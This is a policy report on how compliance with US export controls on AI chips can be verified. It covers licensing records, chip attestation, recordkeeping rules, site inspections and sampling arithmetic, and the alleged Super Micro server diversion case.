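# Verifying compliance with AI chip export controls through licensing records and chip attestation

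## The export rules and the facts a company must prove

The United States restricts who may receive its most powerful AI chips, where those chips may go and, since November 2026, whom foreign data centers may serve with them. These restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the EAR, issues export licenses and investigates violations. A company that sells, ships or hosts these chips may have to show that it followed the rules. Two kinds of record can help: administrative records, such as licenses, shipping declarations and customer files, and attestations, which are signed statements that chips can produce about their own identity and state for an outsider to check.

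According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover everything physically in the United States, US-origin goods anywhere in the world, foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, and certain foreign goods made directly with American technology or software. The last category is important for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. An item in any of these categories is "subject to the EAR", which means only that BIS has jurisdiction over it. Whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it.

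The controls on AI chips date from October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule aimed at China. A year later, BIS (2023) simplified the technical test for a controlled chip, extended the license requirement to more countries and began to consider where a buyer's parent company has its headquarters. In January 2025, at the very end of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for tiered licensing across the whole world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and never did. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau. On November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS,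 2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, added license requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion (the movement of chips to places, holders or uses that their authorization does not allow) and introduced the first controls on renting out computing power. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and may still change it. Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI", so an "SI chip" is an AI chip.

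### Which chips the rules cover

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The first digit gives the broad category, 3 for electronics and 4 for computers. AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Some products that contain such a chip are classified elsewhere on the list, for instance because they also encrypt data, and paragraphs ending in ".z" cover those. This report calls all of these products "covered chips."

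Two numbers decide whether a chip falls under the main parts of 3A090. The more important is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed at multiplying two numbers and adding a third, in trillions of these operations per second. The 2 is there because datasheets by convention count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the headline speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size in bits of the largest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together, and if it works at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

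A hypothetical chip's datasheet lists 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, 500 trillion at 16 bits and 60 trillion at 32 bits. Multiplying each speed in trillions by its bit length gives 8,000, 8,000 and 1,920, and the chip's TPP is the highest of these, 8,000. The datasheet also lists 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits "with sparsity", which means the chip skips zeros in the data. That figure would double the TPP to 16,000, but BIS counts only the speed without sparsity.

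The second number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters. (Only circuits with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area.) If the invented chip measures 800 square millimeters, its density is 10. The thresholds combine the two numbers:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
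| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The invented chip has a TPP of 8,000, well above the 4,800 threshold in the table's first line. If the designer halves the chip's speed, TPP drops to 4,000 and density to 5, which moves the chip from 3A090.a to 3A090.b. If the designer instead halves the size of the chip, TPP also drops to 4,000, but density stays at 10 and the chip remains in 3A090.a. The table's second line is meant to cover chips like this, whose TPP is low only because they are small. Neither entry covers chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers, so most ordinary graphics cards fall outside both.

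These calculations all use claimed figures. BIS takes the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, and nobody has to run the chip. Contract factories may know little about what a customer's design can do, so BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip they make belongs in 3A090.a until someone shows otherwise. A datasheet from a designer that BIS has approved can be enough to overcome this presumption. So can a statement from the factory, or from an approved packaging company, that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule left designers in countries that face a license requirement with fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

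### How a chip changes hands

The EAR distinguish exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If a company ships a server from Texas to a buyer in Singapore, that is an export, a shipment out of the United States. If the buyer sends the server on to Malaysia, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian holder then hands it to a second company in the same building, that is an in-country transfer, which BIS defines as a change in end use or end user within one foreign country. An in-country transfer can happen without the server being moved. A shipment that passes through other countries on its way counts as an export to its stated destination.

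Quite a few parties can stand between the drawing of a chip and its use:

- The chip designer draws up the chip, pays a factory to make it and publishes the figures that fix its classification.
- The server maker mounts chips on boards and builds them into machines, so it is often the party that knows which chip went into which box.
- A distributor may buy the machines and resell them, sometimes through further resellers.
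- The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that the paperwork names as the final recipient.
- The data center operator houses, powers and runs the machines, and may or may not own them.
- The cloud customer rents computing power over the internet and may never see a chip.

One company can fill several of these roles, and a large cloud company may fill the last three at once for its own research. The legal terms only partly match these roles. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the end-user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, excluding forwarding agents and other intermediaries. This definition works well for a machine tool but less well for a rented server, because the operator receives it and the renters use it.

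For years the rules did not cover companies that rented chips. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, a view it repeated in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country without anyone needing a license for the rental. The remote-access control of November 2026 now closes part of that gap.

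### What a company knows and where its parent sits

Many duties under the EAR apply only if a company has "knowledge" of some fact, such as where a chip will end up. BIS defines knowledge more broadly than people do in everyday speech. It includes being certain or nearly certain of a fact, and also being aware of a "high probability" that it is true or will become true. Investigators can infer that awareness if the company consciously disregarded facts it had or willfully avoided learning others. For example, ignorance does not protect an exporter that deliberately avoids asking why a small trading firm wants 2,000 servers.

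The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains how to apply the standard in *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*. Under this guidance, a company should first decide whether there are "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper destination, user or use. This check matters because one of the EAR's ten general prohibitions bars anyone from proceeding with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

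Data collected from chips after sale can change what a company can be said to know. A log that places a server in the wrong country is useful evidence for an exporter that acts on it, but if the exporter files the log away unread, it could later serve as evidence of conscious disregard. Some companies may see that risk as a reason not to keep such records.

The EAR sort countries into groups, and the most important one for AI chips is Country Group D:5. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this group as the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The chip rules add Macau. A shipment of covered chips to an address in any of these places needs a license.

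BIS also requires a license for shipments to other countries if the recipient, or the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Under these rules, a Frankfurt subsidiary with a parent in Shenzhen is a Chinese customer. Headquarters can also exempt a buyer, since the new requirement for five countries does not apply to recipients with an American parent, provided that someone files the necessary reports. Without the headquarters test, a restricted company could get around the rules by renting an office abroad. But the test makes compliance depend on who ultimately owns the recipient, which can't be determined from a delivery note and can change overnight when one company buys another.

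### Six facts

Out of these rules come six facts on which compliance can turn.

1. Which chip it is. The classification follows from the model, so a record has to tie a physical unit to a model, ideally by serial number.
2. How many there are. License applicants must state the aggregate TPP of what they want to ship, and BIS generally limits the licensed quantity to the number on the purchase order. The remote-access control has a threshold as well, an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, which 1,500 of the invented chips would reach.
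3. Where they are. Both the country and, under some licenses, the exact site can matter.
4. Who holds them. This means the company in possession and whoever ultimately owns that company.
5. Who uses them. In a rented data center the users are the cloud customers, and their purpose can count too: the remote-access control exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts to show people.
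6. Whether all this stayed true over time. A reexport, a resale or a new tenant can turn a lawful shipment into a violation months later.

Some of these facts are harder to establish than others. The first three are physical, so an inspector or an instrument can in principle observe them. Ownership and tenancy are recorded in contracts and company registers, and no measurement of a chip will reveal who controls its owner. The sixth fact requires the company to keep proving the other five, since a single check covers only the day it is made.

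### Checking a claim and acting on it

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Avellar defines verification as obtaining information that settles, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. Stopping a violation also requires enforcement, which means investigating the suspicious case and acting against the violator if the investigation confirms a violation.

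Avellar divides verification into end-location, end-user and end-use checks. The location check covers the third fact above, and the other two cover the fourth and fifth. None of them separately covers the identity and number of the chips, but a location check is of little use unless the verifier knows which chip responded and how many others did not. BIS could carry out the checks itself or leave them to exporters or independent auditors, although no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. In practice, companies will do much of the checking. Avellar reports that, as of July 2026, BIS was struggling to run its existing checks on a small budget and outdated technology, and that the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap.

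A regulator also uses this evidence to find out whether the chips were diverted, while a company whose duty depends on knowledge uses it to show what it knew and how it responded to warning signs. If a skilled forger deceives an exporter, the exporter might be able to show that it acted properly even though the chips are in the wrong country.

Both of them have to trust that nobody has altered the records, and three tools from cryptography help with that.

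A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one digit in a shipping declaration produces a completely different hash, and with a sound formula there is no practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A company can give a regulator the hash of a customer file today and hand over the file itself two years later. The regulator can then recompute the hash to check whether the file has changed, but the hashes will match even if the file was false from the start.

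A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Someone who steals the private key can produce equally valid signatures, and a valid signature doesn't show that the file's contents are true.

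The verifier still needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a trusted party, that a given public key belongs to a given holder. A chip manufacturer can place a private key inside each chip at the factory and issue a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then check the certificate, check the chip's signature, and conclude that the message came from a genuine chip of that make. This is strong evidence of the first fact but no evidence of the fourth, because the certificate would still be valid if the buyer in Singapore resold the server tomorrow.

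## Licenses, shipping declarations and customer files

The paperwork for an AI chip begins before the chip leaves the United States, and sometimes before a factory has made it. Suppose a server maker in Texas sells 100 servers to a data center company in Singapore with Singaporean owners. Each server holds eight of the hypothetical chips described earlier, so the order comes to 800 chips with an aggregate TPP of 6,400,000. Since November 19, 2026, the Texas company has needed a license for a sale like this. The servers would normally leave seven kinds of document behind them:

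| Document | Who makes it | What it contains | Who checks it | Chip serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer file | Exporter | Buyer's identity, owners, business and plans | Exporter's compliance staff; BIS if it asks | Not normally |
| End-user statement | Foreign buyer and recipient | Intended use, with signatures | Exporter, then BIS | Not normally |
| License application | Exporter | Parties, classification, model, quantity, aggregate TPP | BIS and other agencies | Not normally |
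| License | BIS | Permitted parties, goods and quantity; conditions | Exporter, before it ships | Only if a condition requires them |
| Export declaration | Exporter or its agent | Parties, destination, classification, quantity, value, license number | Customs officers and BIS | Not normally |
| Delivery record | Carrier and recipient | Place, date, number of packages | Exporter | Sometimes, on the packing list |
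| Later reports | Usually the exporter | Whatever the license or exception requires | BIS | Only if the terms require them |

### From customer file to delivery

The customer file comes first because the exporter can't tell whether it needs a license until it knows who the buyer is. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the headquarters test applies wherever the buyer is located. The file therefore needs evidence of the buyer's ownership up to its ultimate parent. It also needs notes on any red flags and how the exporter resolved them.

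Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* also advises sellers to check that a buyer has the power, cooling and floor space for the machines it wants. Few other claims in a customer file can be checked against physical limits. An eight-chip server can draw around 10 kilowatts, so the Singapore company needs roughly a megawatt for this order alone, far more than an ordinary office suite can supply.

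The exporter then applies for the license. Under BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the EAR on applications, only a person in the United States may apply to export from the United States, although a foreign company may apply for a reexport license. The applicant files through SNAP-R, BIS's online system, and must give the name and address of every party to the transaction. If the applicant is unsure whether someone counts as a party, it should name them anyway and describe what they do. A license obtained without disclosing these facts is void.

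BIS keeps license applications confidential unless a senior Commerce official approves their release, so outside auditors, banks and landlords have no public register for checking a license a customer claims to hold. They have to rely on a copy from the customer or on the exporter's word.

For many license applications, the exporter also collects a signed statement of the intended use from the foreign buyer and recipient. If the servers turn up somewhere else, investigators can question the people who signed it.

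If BIS approves the application, the license lists the permitted parties and quantity and may add conditions. The exporter has to pass those conditions on to the parties they bind. A license for 800 chips does not normally identify the individual chips. If the buyer sold the servers and later replaced them with others of the same model, an inspector who had only the license would count 800 chips and find nothing wrong.

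When the servers ship, the exporter or its freight agent files an electronic declaration in the Automated Export System, a government database. For products in the ".z" paragraphs of the control list, BIS requires a declaration for every destination, even below the usual $2,500 threshold, as Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024) reported. Officials can compare the parties and quantities on the declaration with those on the license. This comparison will catch an exporter that ships 900 chips on a license for 800, but it is much less useful against one that never mentions chips. Prosecutors have alleged that smugglers declared theirs as "adapters".

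The delivery record is an ordinary commercial document, usually a carrier's proof of delivery with a packing list. It may be the first document in the chain to give serial numbers, because the server maker needs them for repairs and warranty claims. The file may well contain no records after delivery. The license conditions determine whether anyone has to report again.

Some chips ship without an individual license under a license exception, a standing permission for transactions that meet set terms. One of these, Notified Advanced Computing, dates from 2023 and covers certain chips just below the main control thresholds. To use it, companies must send BIS data on the chip (including its TPP), the names of the parties, and the volume and value of the shipment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024). BIS can then see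 how much computing power is moving and between whom, but the data doesn't identify individual chips.

### What companies must keep

Companies hold most of these documents, which are useful as evidence only if the company still has them when BIS asks. Under the EAR's record-keeping rules (15 CFR Part 762), companies must keep contracts, correspondence, notes, memoranda, financial records, export declarations, end-user statements and any other record pertaining to the transaction. The rules apply to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in the transaction, including freight forwarders, and to companies abroad that the EAR require to keep records. Exporters do not need to keep copies of documents they filed through SNAP-R, because BIS already has them.

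Part 762 mainly requires a company to keep records that it makes or obtains. It generally does not require the company to seek further information.

The recordkeeping rules also cover negotiations. A company can discard a bare inquiry that it turned down, unless a reasonably prudent exporter would have thought the proposed deal likely to lead to a violation. So if the Texas company refuses a trading firm that can't explain why it wants 2,000 servers, it should keep the emails, which could be important if the same firm buys from someone else.

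Companies must keep the records for five years from the export, any known reexport, in-country transfer or diversion, or any other end to the transaction, whichever comes last. If the servers leave Texas on March 1, 2027 and nothing further happens, the duty runs until March 1, 2032. If the exporter learns that the buyer sent them on to Malaysia in June 2030, the duty runs until June 2035. A resale that the exporter never hears about does not extend the duty.

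BIS can ask a company in the United States to hand over its records free of charge. If the company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the Commerce Department can ask a court to enforce it. Companies abroad that have to keep records must also produce them on request, but Part 762 sets out no subpoena procedure for them. BIS may also have little leverage over a foreign company that doesn't mind losing access to American goods. Once any US agency has asked for a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five-year retention period ends.

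The version of Part 762 in force in August 2026 required exporters of certain firearms to keep a record of each weapon's serial number, make, model and caliber, but had no equivalent requirement for chips. It also let companies discard warranty and inspection certificates, including those for AI servers, even though these might list serial numbers. The exception was warranty certificates for certain firearms at foreign addresses, which companies had to keep.

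Part 762 is stricter about copies. A company that keeps reproductions instead of originals needs a system that preserves the first image and records every change, who made it and when, in a form that nobody can alter afterwards, which comes close to a tamper-evident log. If the system stores digital images, the company must be able to find all the records of a transaction by party, country or document reference number, but not by serial number. An inspector who reads the serial number off a suspicious server in Malaysia may therefore have no quick way to find the export file in Texas.

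The November 2026 rule lists Part 762 among the parts of the EAR it amends. The change may be mostly housekeeping. The August version cross-referenced license exceptions that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule abolished several of these exceptions but kept the one for chip manufacturing. BIS would have needed to delete references to the abolished ones. It may also have added a reference to the new reports for American-owned buyers, so exporters should check the amended text before relying on the old list.

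### Proof by certification: the January 2026 rule

BIS asks for much more documentation than usual for some chips bound for China and Macau. The January 2026 rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS reviews applications case by case if the chips ship from the United States and the exporter makes a series of certifications. Otherwise, it applies a presumption of denial. The exporter can submit the certifications with the application or commit to submitting them before export, so BIS may decide on some applications before it has all the evidence.

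In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security commits to "routinely" confirming relevant parts of the certifications, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It can confirm much more of some certifications than of others.

The requirement to test chips before export is the easiest to check. An independent laboratory must review every shipment and confirm that the chips' computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed do not exceed the figures in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in any party to the deal. BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. Since the chips are still in the United States, BIS could presumably have a second laboratory repeat the test.

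The laboratory has to test only a representative sample of the chips, which it picks itself, and the rule sets no sample size. A small sample could miss a few chips in a large batch that are more powerful than the rest. If a fraction *f* of the batch is made up of such chips and the laboratory tests *n* chips at random, the chance that it misses them all is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* is 1 percent, a sample of 50 misses them all about 60 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5 percent of the time. The rule also does not require the laboratory to record serial numbers, although it may be the last independent party to handle the chips before export.

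To meet the 50 percent limit, the exporter must supply evidence that the aggregate TPP of the chips sent to China and Macau will be no more than half the aggregate TPP of the same products shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The US total runs from the first US commercial shipment to the application. If American customers have received 200,000 units of a model, up to 100,000 may go to China and Macau.

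The rule's preamble describes the limit slightly differently, as a share of the product shipped. This makes no difference for a single model, because every unit has the same TPP. It could matter if an application covers several models and BIS adds them together. For example, American customers might have bought 100,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 and 100,000 with a TPP of 4,000. If the exporter wants to send China 60,000 of the first and 30,000 of the second, its shipments to China would equal 45 percent of the American total by units but 54 percent by computing power.

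BIS can check the China side of this ratio quite well, since exporters have to declare what they send there. It may know more than the exporter, which sees only its own sales and may not know what distributors have shipped. Chips made abroad must also enter the United States for testing, and the administration has put a 25 percent tariff on them, so there should be import records to compare with the export declarations.

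The American sales figure in the ratio comes from the seller's records. BIS can ask to see them, but they show only who bought the chips. In the smuggling cases that Morrison Foerster describes, straw buyers allegedly passed off chips bound for China as purchases for American customers. Those chips would count as domestic sales in the seller's records, and every two would allow one more licensed export to China.

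Customer screening is much harder to verify. The exporter must obtain a description of how the recipient screens its customers to keep military users and other barred parties from using the chips remotely. It must also give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or have an ultimate parent there. A recipient that rents out the chips must agree not to pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to users not disclosed in the license, unless BIS authorizes it.

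BIS can compare the names on the list of users with its own lists of restricted parties, but it can't tell whether the list of users is complete. Even a list that is accurate on the day of the application may soon be out of date, because a cloud company can take on new customers every day. BIS also can't tell from a written procedure whether a data center in China follows it.

The certification about supply may be the hardest to test. The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Order books and delivery times can support this claim, but proving it would require knowing what the factories would have made without the Chinese orders, which no document records.

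### Five more countries and the American exclusion

The November 2026 rule requires a license to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of those countries. This brought ordinary sales in these large data center markets into the licensing system. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further license requirements or a worse standing in the export control system.

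An exporter, reexporter or company transferring chips within a country must file a report to use the exemption for American-owned buyers. If the Texas company sold its servers to the Singapore branch of an American cloud company, it could file this report instead of applying for a license.

This probably spares BIS a large number of applications from well-known companies. But the chips then have no license, and so no license conditions, and the report is the government's main record that they were sent to an exempt buyer. The exemption depends entirely on ownership, so if the American branch later sells the servers to a local company, that in-country transfer needs a license.

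BIS publishes the instructions for these reports on its website and warns that they may change. An exporter would be wise to save a dated copy of the version it followed, since an investigator may ask about a shipment several years later, when the instructions may be different.

Importing countries also produce records, and the EAR already use some of them. Part 762 requires keeping the end-user statements that China's Ministry of Commerce issues for certain imports, along with certain Hong Kong import and export licenses. Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of American origin needs a permit and must give at least 30 days' notice. The Malaysian permit is especially useful because it covers the onward journey, which an American exporter may know nothing about. If Malaysian and American officials compared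 their files, they could spot chips that entered the country under an American license and left without a Malaysian permit. But this works only if the foreign government shares its data and smugglers apply for permits.

### How much BIS can check

All this gives BIS much more to read. Before it added the five countries, BIS expected the January rule alone to bring in about 100 more license applications a year. Under the November rule, data centers that already serve Chinese-headquartered customers on a large scale also have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain licenses if they want to continue.

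BIS estimates that its standard application takes 29.7 minutes to complete and an export declaration takes three minutes. Even if these averages are too low, they suggest that making a claim about a shipment is much easier than investigating one. For example, checking that a Singapore company has a megawatt of spare power could take an official days and might require a flight.

Congress raised the BIS budget by 23 percent for fiscal year 2026 and set aside several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement. That July, Avellar still found the agency struggling with its existing checks. More money may help, but each conditional license adds years of monitoring. If BIS grants these licenses faster than it adds staff to monitor them, compliance will increasingly depend on the companies' honesty.

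### The paperwork against the six facts

The documents are strongest as evidence of how many chips an exporter meant to send, and to whom. The purchase order, application, license, declaration and packing list all give a quantity, and different parties hold them, so a forger who wants to change 800 to 900 has to change it in several places, including government databases. The documents also show who is legally responsible, because they identify who signed the end-user statement and who filed the declaration. If either of them lied, prosecutors can use the document against them.

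These documents establish the chip model but are weaker evidence of which individual chips are involved. For exports to China, an independent laboratory also tests a sample of the model, but the rules do not generally require anyone to link a license to particular serial numbers. Exporters could add that link at little cost, because server makers usually have the serial numbers already. BIS could also make it a license condition.

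The records are good evidence of where the chips are and who has them up to the point of delivery. A carrier's receipt shows that a certain number of crates reached a certain address, and the customer file shows who owned the company there when the exporter last checked. A forged receipt or a front company can make this evidence misleading. Even genuine records don't show where the chips are or who has them a week later.

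Most of the paperwork identifies only the intended users of the chips. The Singapore company may sincerely plan to rent its servers to local banks, then lose the banks and rent to anyone who asks. Its end-user statement would have been true when signed, and nothing in the exporter's file would look wrong.

Paperwork is least useful for checking whether the recorded facts stayed true over time. A later report can help if a license condition requires one, but it usually comes from the company whose conduct is in doubt. BIS has asked companies for fuller records in the past. A special provision of Part 762 for certain goods sent to Libya requires companies to record where in the country the goods are to be used, who may have temporary access to them, and when they are used up, destroyed, sent elsewhere or returned to the United States. As of August 2026, Part 762 had no such provision for AI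 chips.

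## Site inspections and prosecuted smuggling cases

Most of the paperwork ends at delivery, so the simplest way to find out whether 100 servers are still in Singapore is to send someone to look. BIS sends its own inspectors, and some sellers send compliance staff. A visit can show which machines are at a site and who is running them that day. It proves more when the inspector checks more of the machines and when the machines are harder to fake. In the largest chip smuggling case so far, prosecutors allege that the defendants faked thousands of machines.

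### Government inspections

BIS calls its inspections end-use checks. It uses a pre-license check to find out whether the buyer is real and reliable before a shipment, and a post-shipment verification to find out what happened to the goods.

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) explains how a post-shipment verification works. BIS analysts use shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports to identify risky shipments. They notify an export control officer, who visits the recipient to confirm that it has the goods and is using them as intended. The analyst then proposes a rating. "Favorable" means full compliance and closes the matter. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because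 the recipient refused access or couldn't be found. After an unfavorable or unverified rating, BIS is supposed to follow up, for example by putting the parties on a watch list or opening an investigation.

An officer inspecting AI servers has to find them, read their serial numbers and compare the numbers with a list. A license does not normally give serial numbers, so the list will usually have to come from the seller.

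The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 54 took place before shipment and 1,786 after. The total covers all controlled products, from machine tools to chemicals, and BIS gives no separate figure for chips. A House bill reproduced on congress.wiki gives the previous year's total as more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries.

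Export control officers stationed at American embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the 2025 checks. There were 11 of these officers in nine locations, according to an undated article, *New era for export enforcement likely to endure, official says*. If there were also 11 in 2025, each made nearly 150 checks on average that year, or about three a week, on top of their other work.

BIS has also struggled to finish the checks it starts. The Office of Inspector General counted 642 post-shipment verifications for 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one for every 14,600. BIS had left 99 of the 642 open in its case system for months or years, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 others, analysts had failed to put Chinese parties on the watch list after an unsatisfactory result. BIS managers learned of these problems from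 the auditors. The case system can't send reminders, so supervisors have to look up each check by hand.

The goods covered by the 23 missed checks were worth $1.75 million in total, so they can't have included a large order of AI servers. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations for closer supervision.

### Sellers' visits and remote inspections

A seller is in some ways better placed than BIS to inspect a customer. It knows the serial numbers of the machines it sold, can require access in the contract, and can stop shipping if the customer refuses.

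*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the chip designer Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, on a do-not-ship list. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it did so because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. A seller can reasonably treat a refusal to open boxes as a red flag, just as BIS would rate such a visit "unverified", though the refusal doesn't prove diversion.

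Site visits by sellers have two weaknesses. The seller makes money from the customer it is inspecting, and it may have no contract with whoever ends up holding the machines. Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer".

Inspectors can also check chips remotely. In a video inspection, an auditor directs someone at the site to walk along the racks with a camera, open particular machines and show their serial numbers. Avellar considers this cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing video. In a mail-in inspection, the owner sends selected chips to a laboratory, which can examine them much more closely than a camera can. This would show that the chips are genuine and that the owner still has access to them, but not where they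 were the week before. It also takes expensive hardware out of service.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares the options on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It rates physical inspections and a system that estimates a chip's location from signal delay as the most feasible. It rates video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software as less robust than the signal system. Physical inspections don't scale as well as the signal system because every additional site needs another visit.

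Avellar reaches a similar view in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide, which is limited to methods that could be in use within about a year. She recommends reserving on-site inspections for high-risk exports, since they work well but take a lot of labor. Signal timing could serve as the first check, followed by a video call or visit if something looks wrong. But it can reveal little about chips in transit or storage, so inspectors would still have to check warehouses.

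Avellar recommends checking buyers with software that searches corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies. This can stop a bad sale but can't monitor the buyer afterwards. An exporter can check the intended use by comparing what the customer declares with public records of its business. Smugglers can get around any of these methods with enough effort, but Avellar argues that a method is still worth having if it makes evasion more expensive.

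### How many chips to check

An inspector at a site with 10,000 chips can check a random sample of serial numbers instead of reading them all. The arithmetic is the same as for the laboratory tests on chips bound for China. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, an inspector who checks a random sample of *n* has a probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ of finding at least one missing. With 100 of the 10,000 chips missing, checking 300 gives about a 95 percent chance of detection. If only 10 are missing, the chance falls to about 26 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would require checking about 2,600 chips, a quarter of the site.

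The size of the fleet has almost no effect on the sample size needed to detect missing chips, as long as the missing fraction stays the same. If 1 percent are missing, a sample of 300 works as well for a fleet of a million chips as for one of 10,000. But a small fraction of a very large fleet is a lot of chips. If 1,000 chips out of a million are missing, a sample of 300 will include none of them about three times out of four.

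Chips are also usually installed eight to a server, and smugglers are likely to take whole servers. An inspector who reads all 304 chips in 38 servers has therefore made only 38 independent checks. If 1 percent of the servers are missing, the chance of finding a gap is about 32 percent. Reading one chip in each of 300 servers raises that chance to about 95 percent.

The formula assumes that the racks are chosen at random. In practice, the inspector has to choose them, preferably on arrival and from a complete list. If the operator chooses them, or learns the sample early enough to prepare, the result is very weak evidence.

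It also assumes that nobody can copy a serial number or move it to another machine, but both are possible with a printed label. If a convincing dummy with the right label replaces every missing server, even a full count won't reveal that any are gone.

Some missing chips have failed and gone back to the manufacturer, so an inspector needs the repair records before treating a missing chip as evidence of diversion.

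### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment in which false serial number labels play a large part. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founder of Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor, conspired to send the company's servers to China without a license. Super Micro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips.

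Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their end user. At least $510 million of the servers allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The March announcement does not include a total for how much of the $2.5 billion reached China, so that figure is best read as the size of the suspicious purchases.

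The main false information in the records was the end user's identity. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account based largely on the indictment, reports that Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to make it look as if the buyer had enough data center space.

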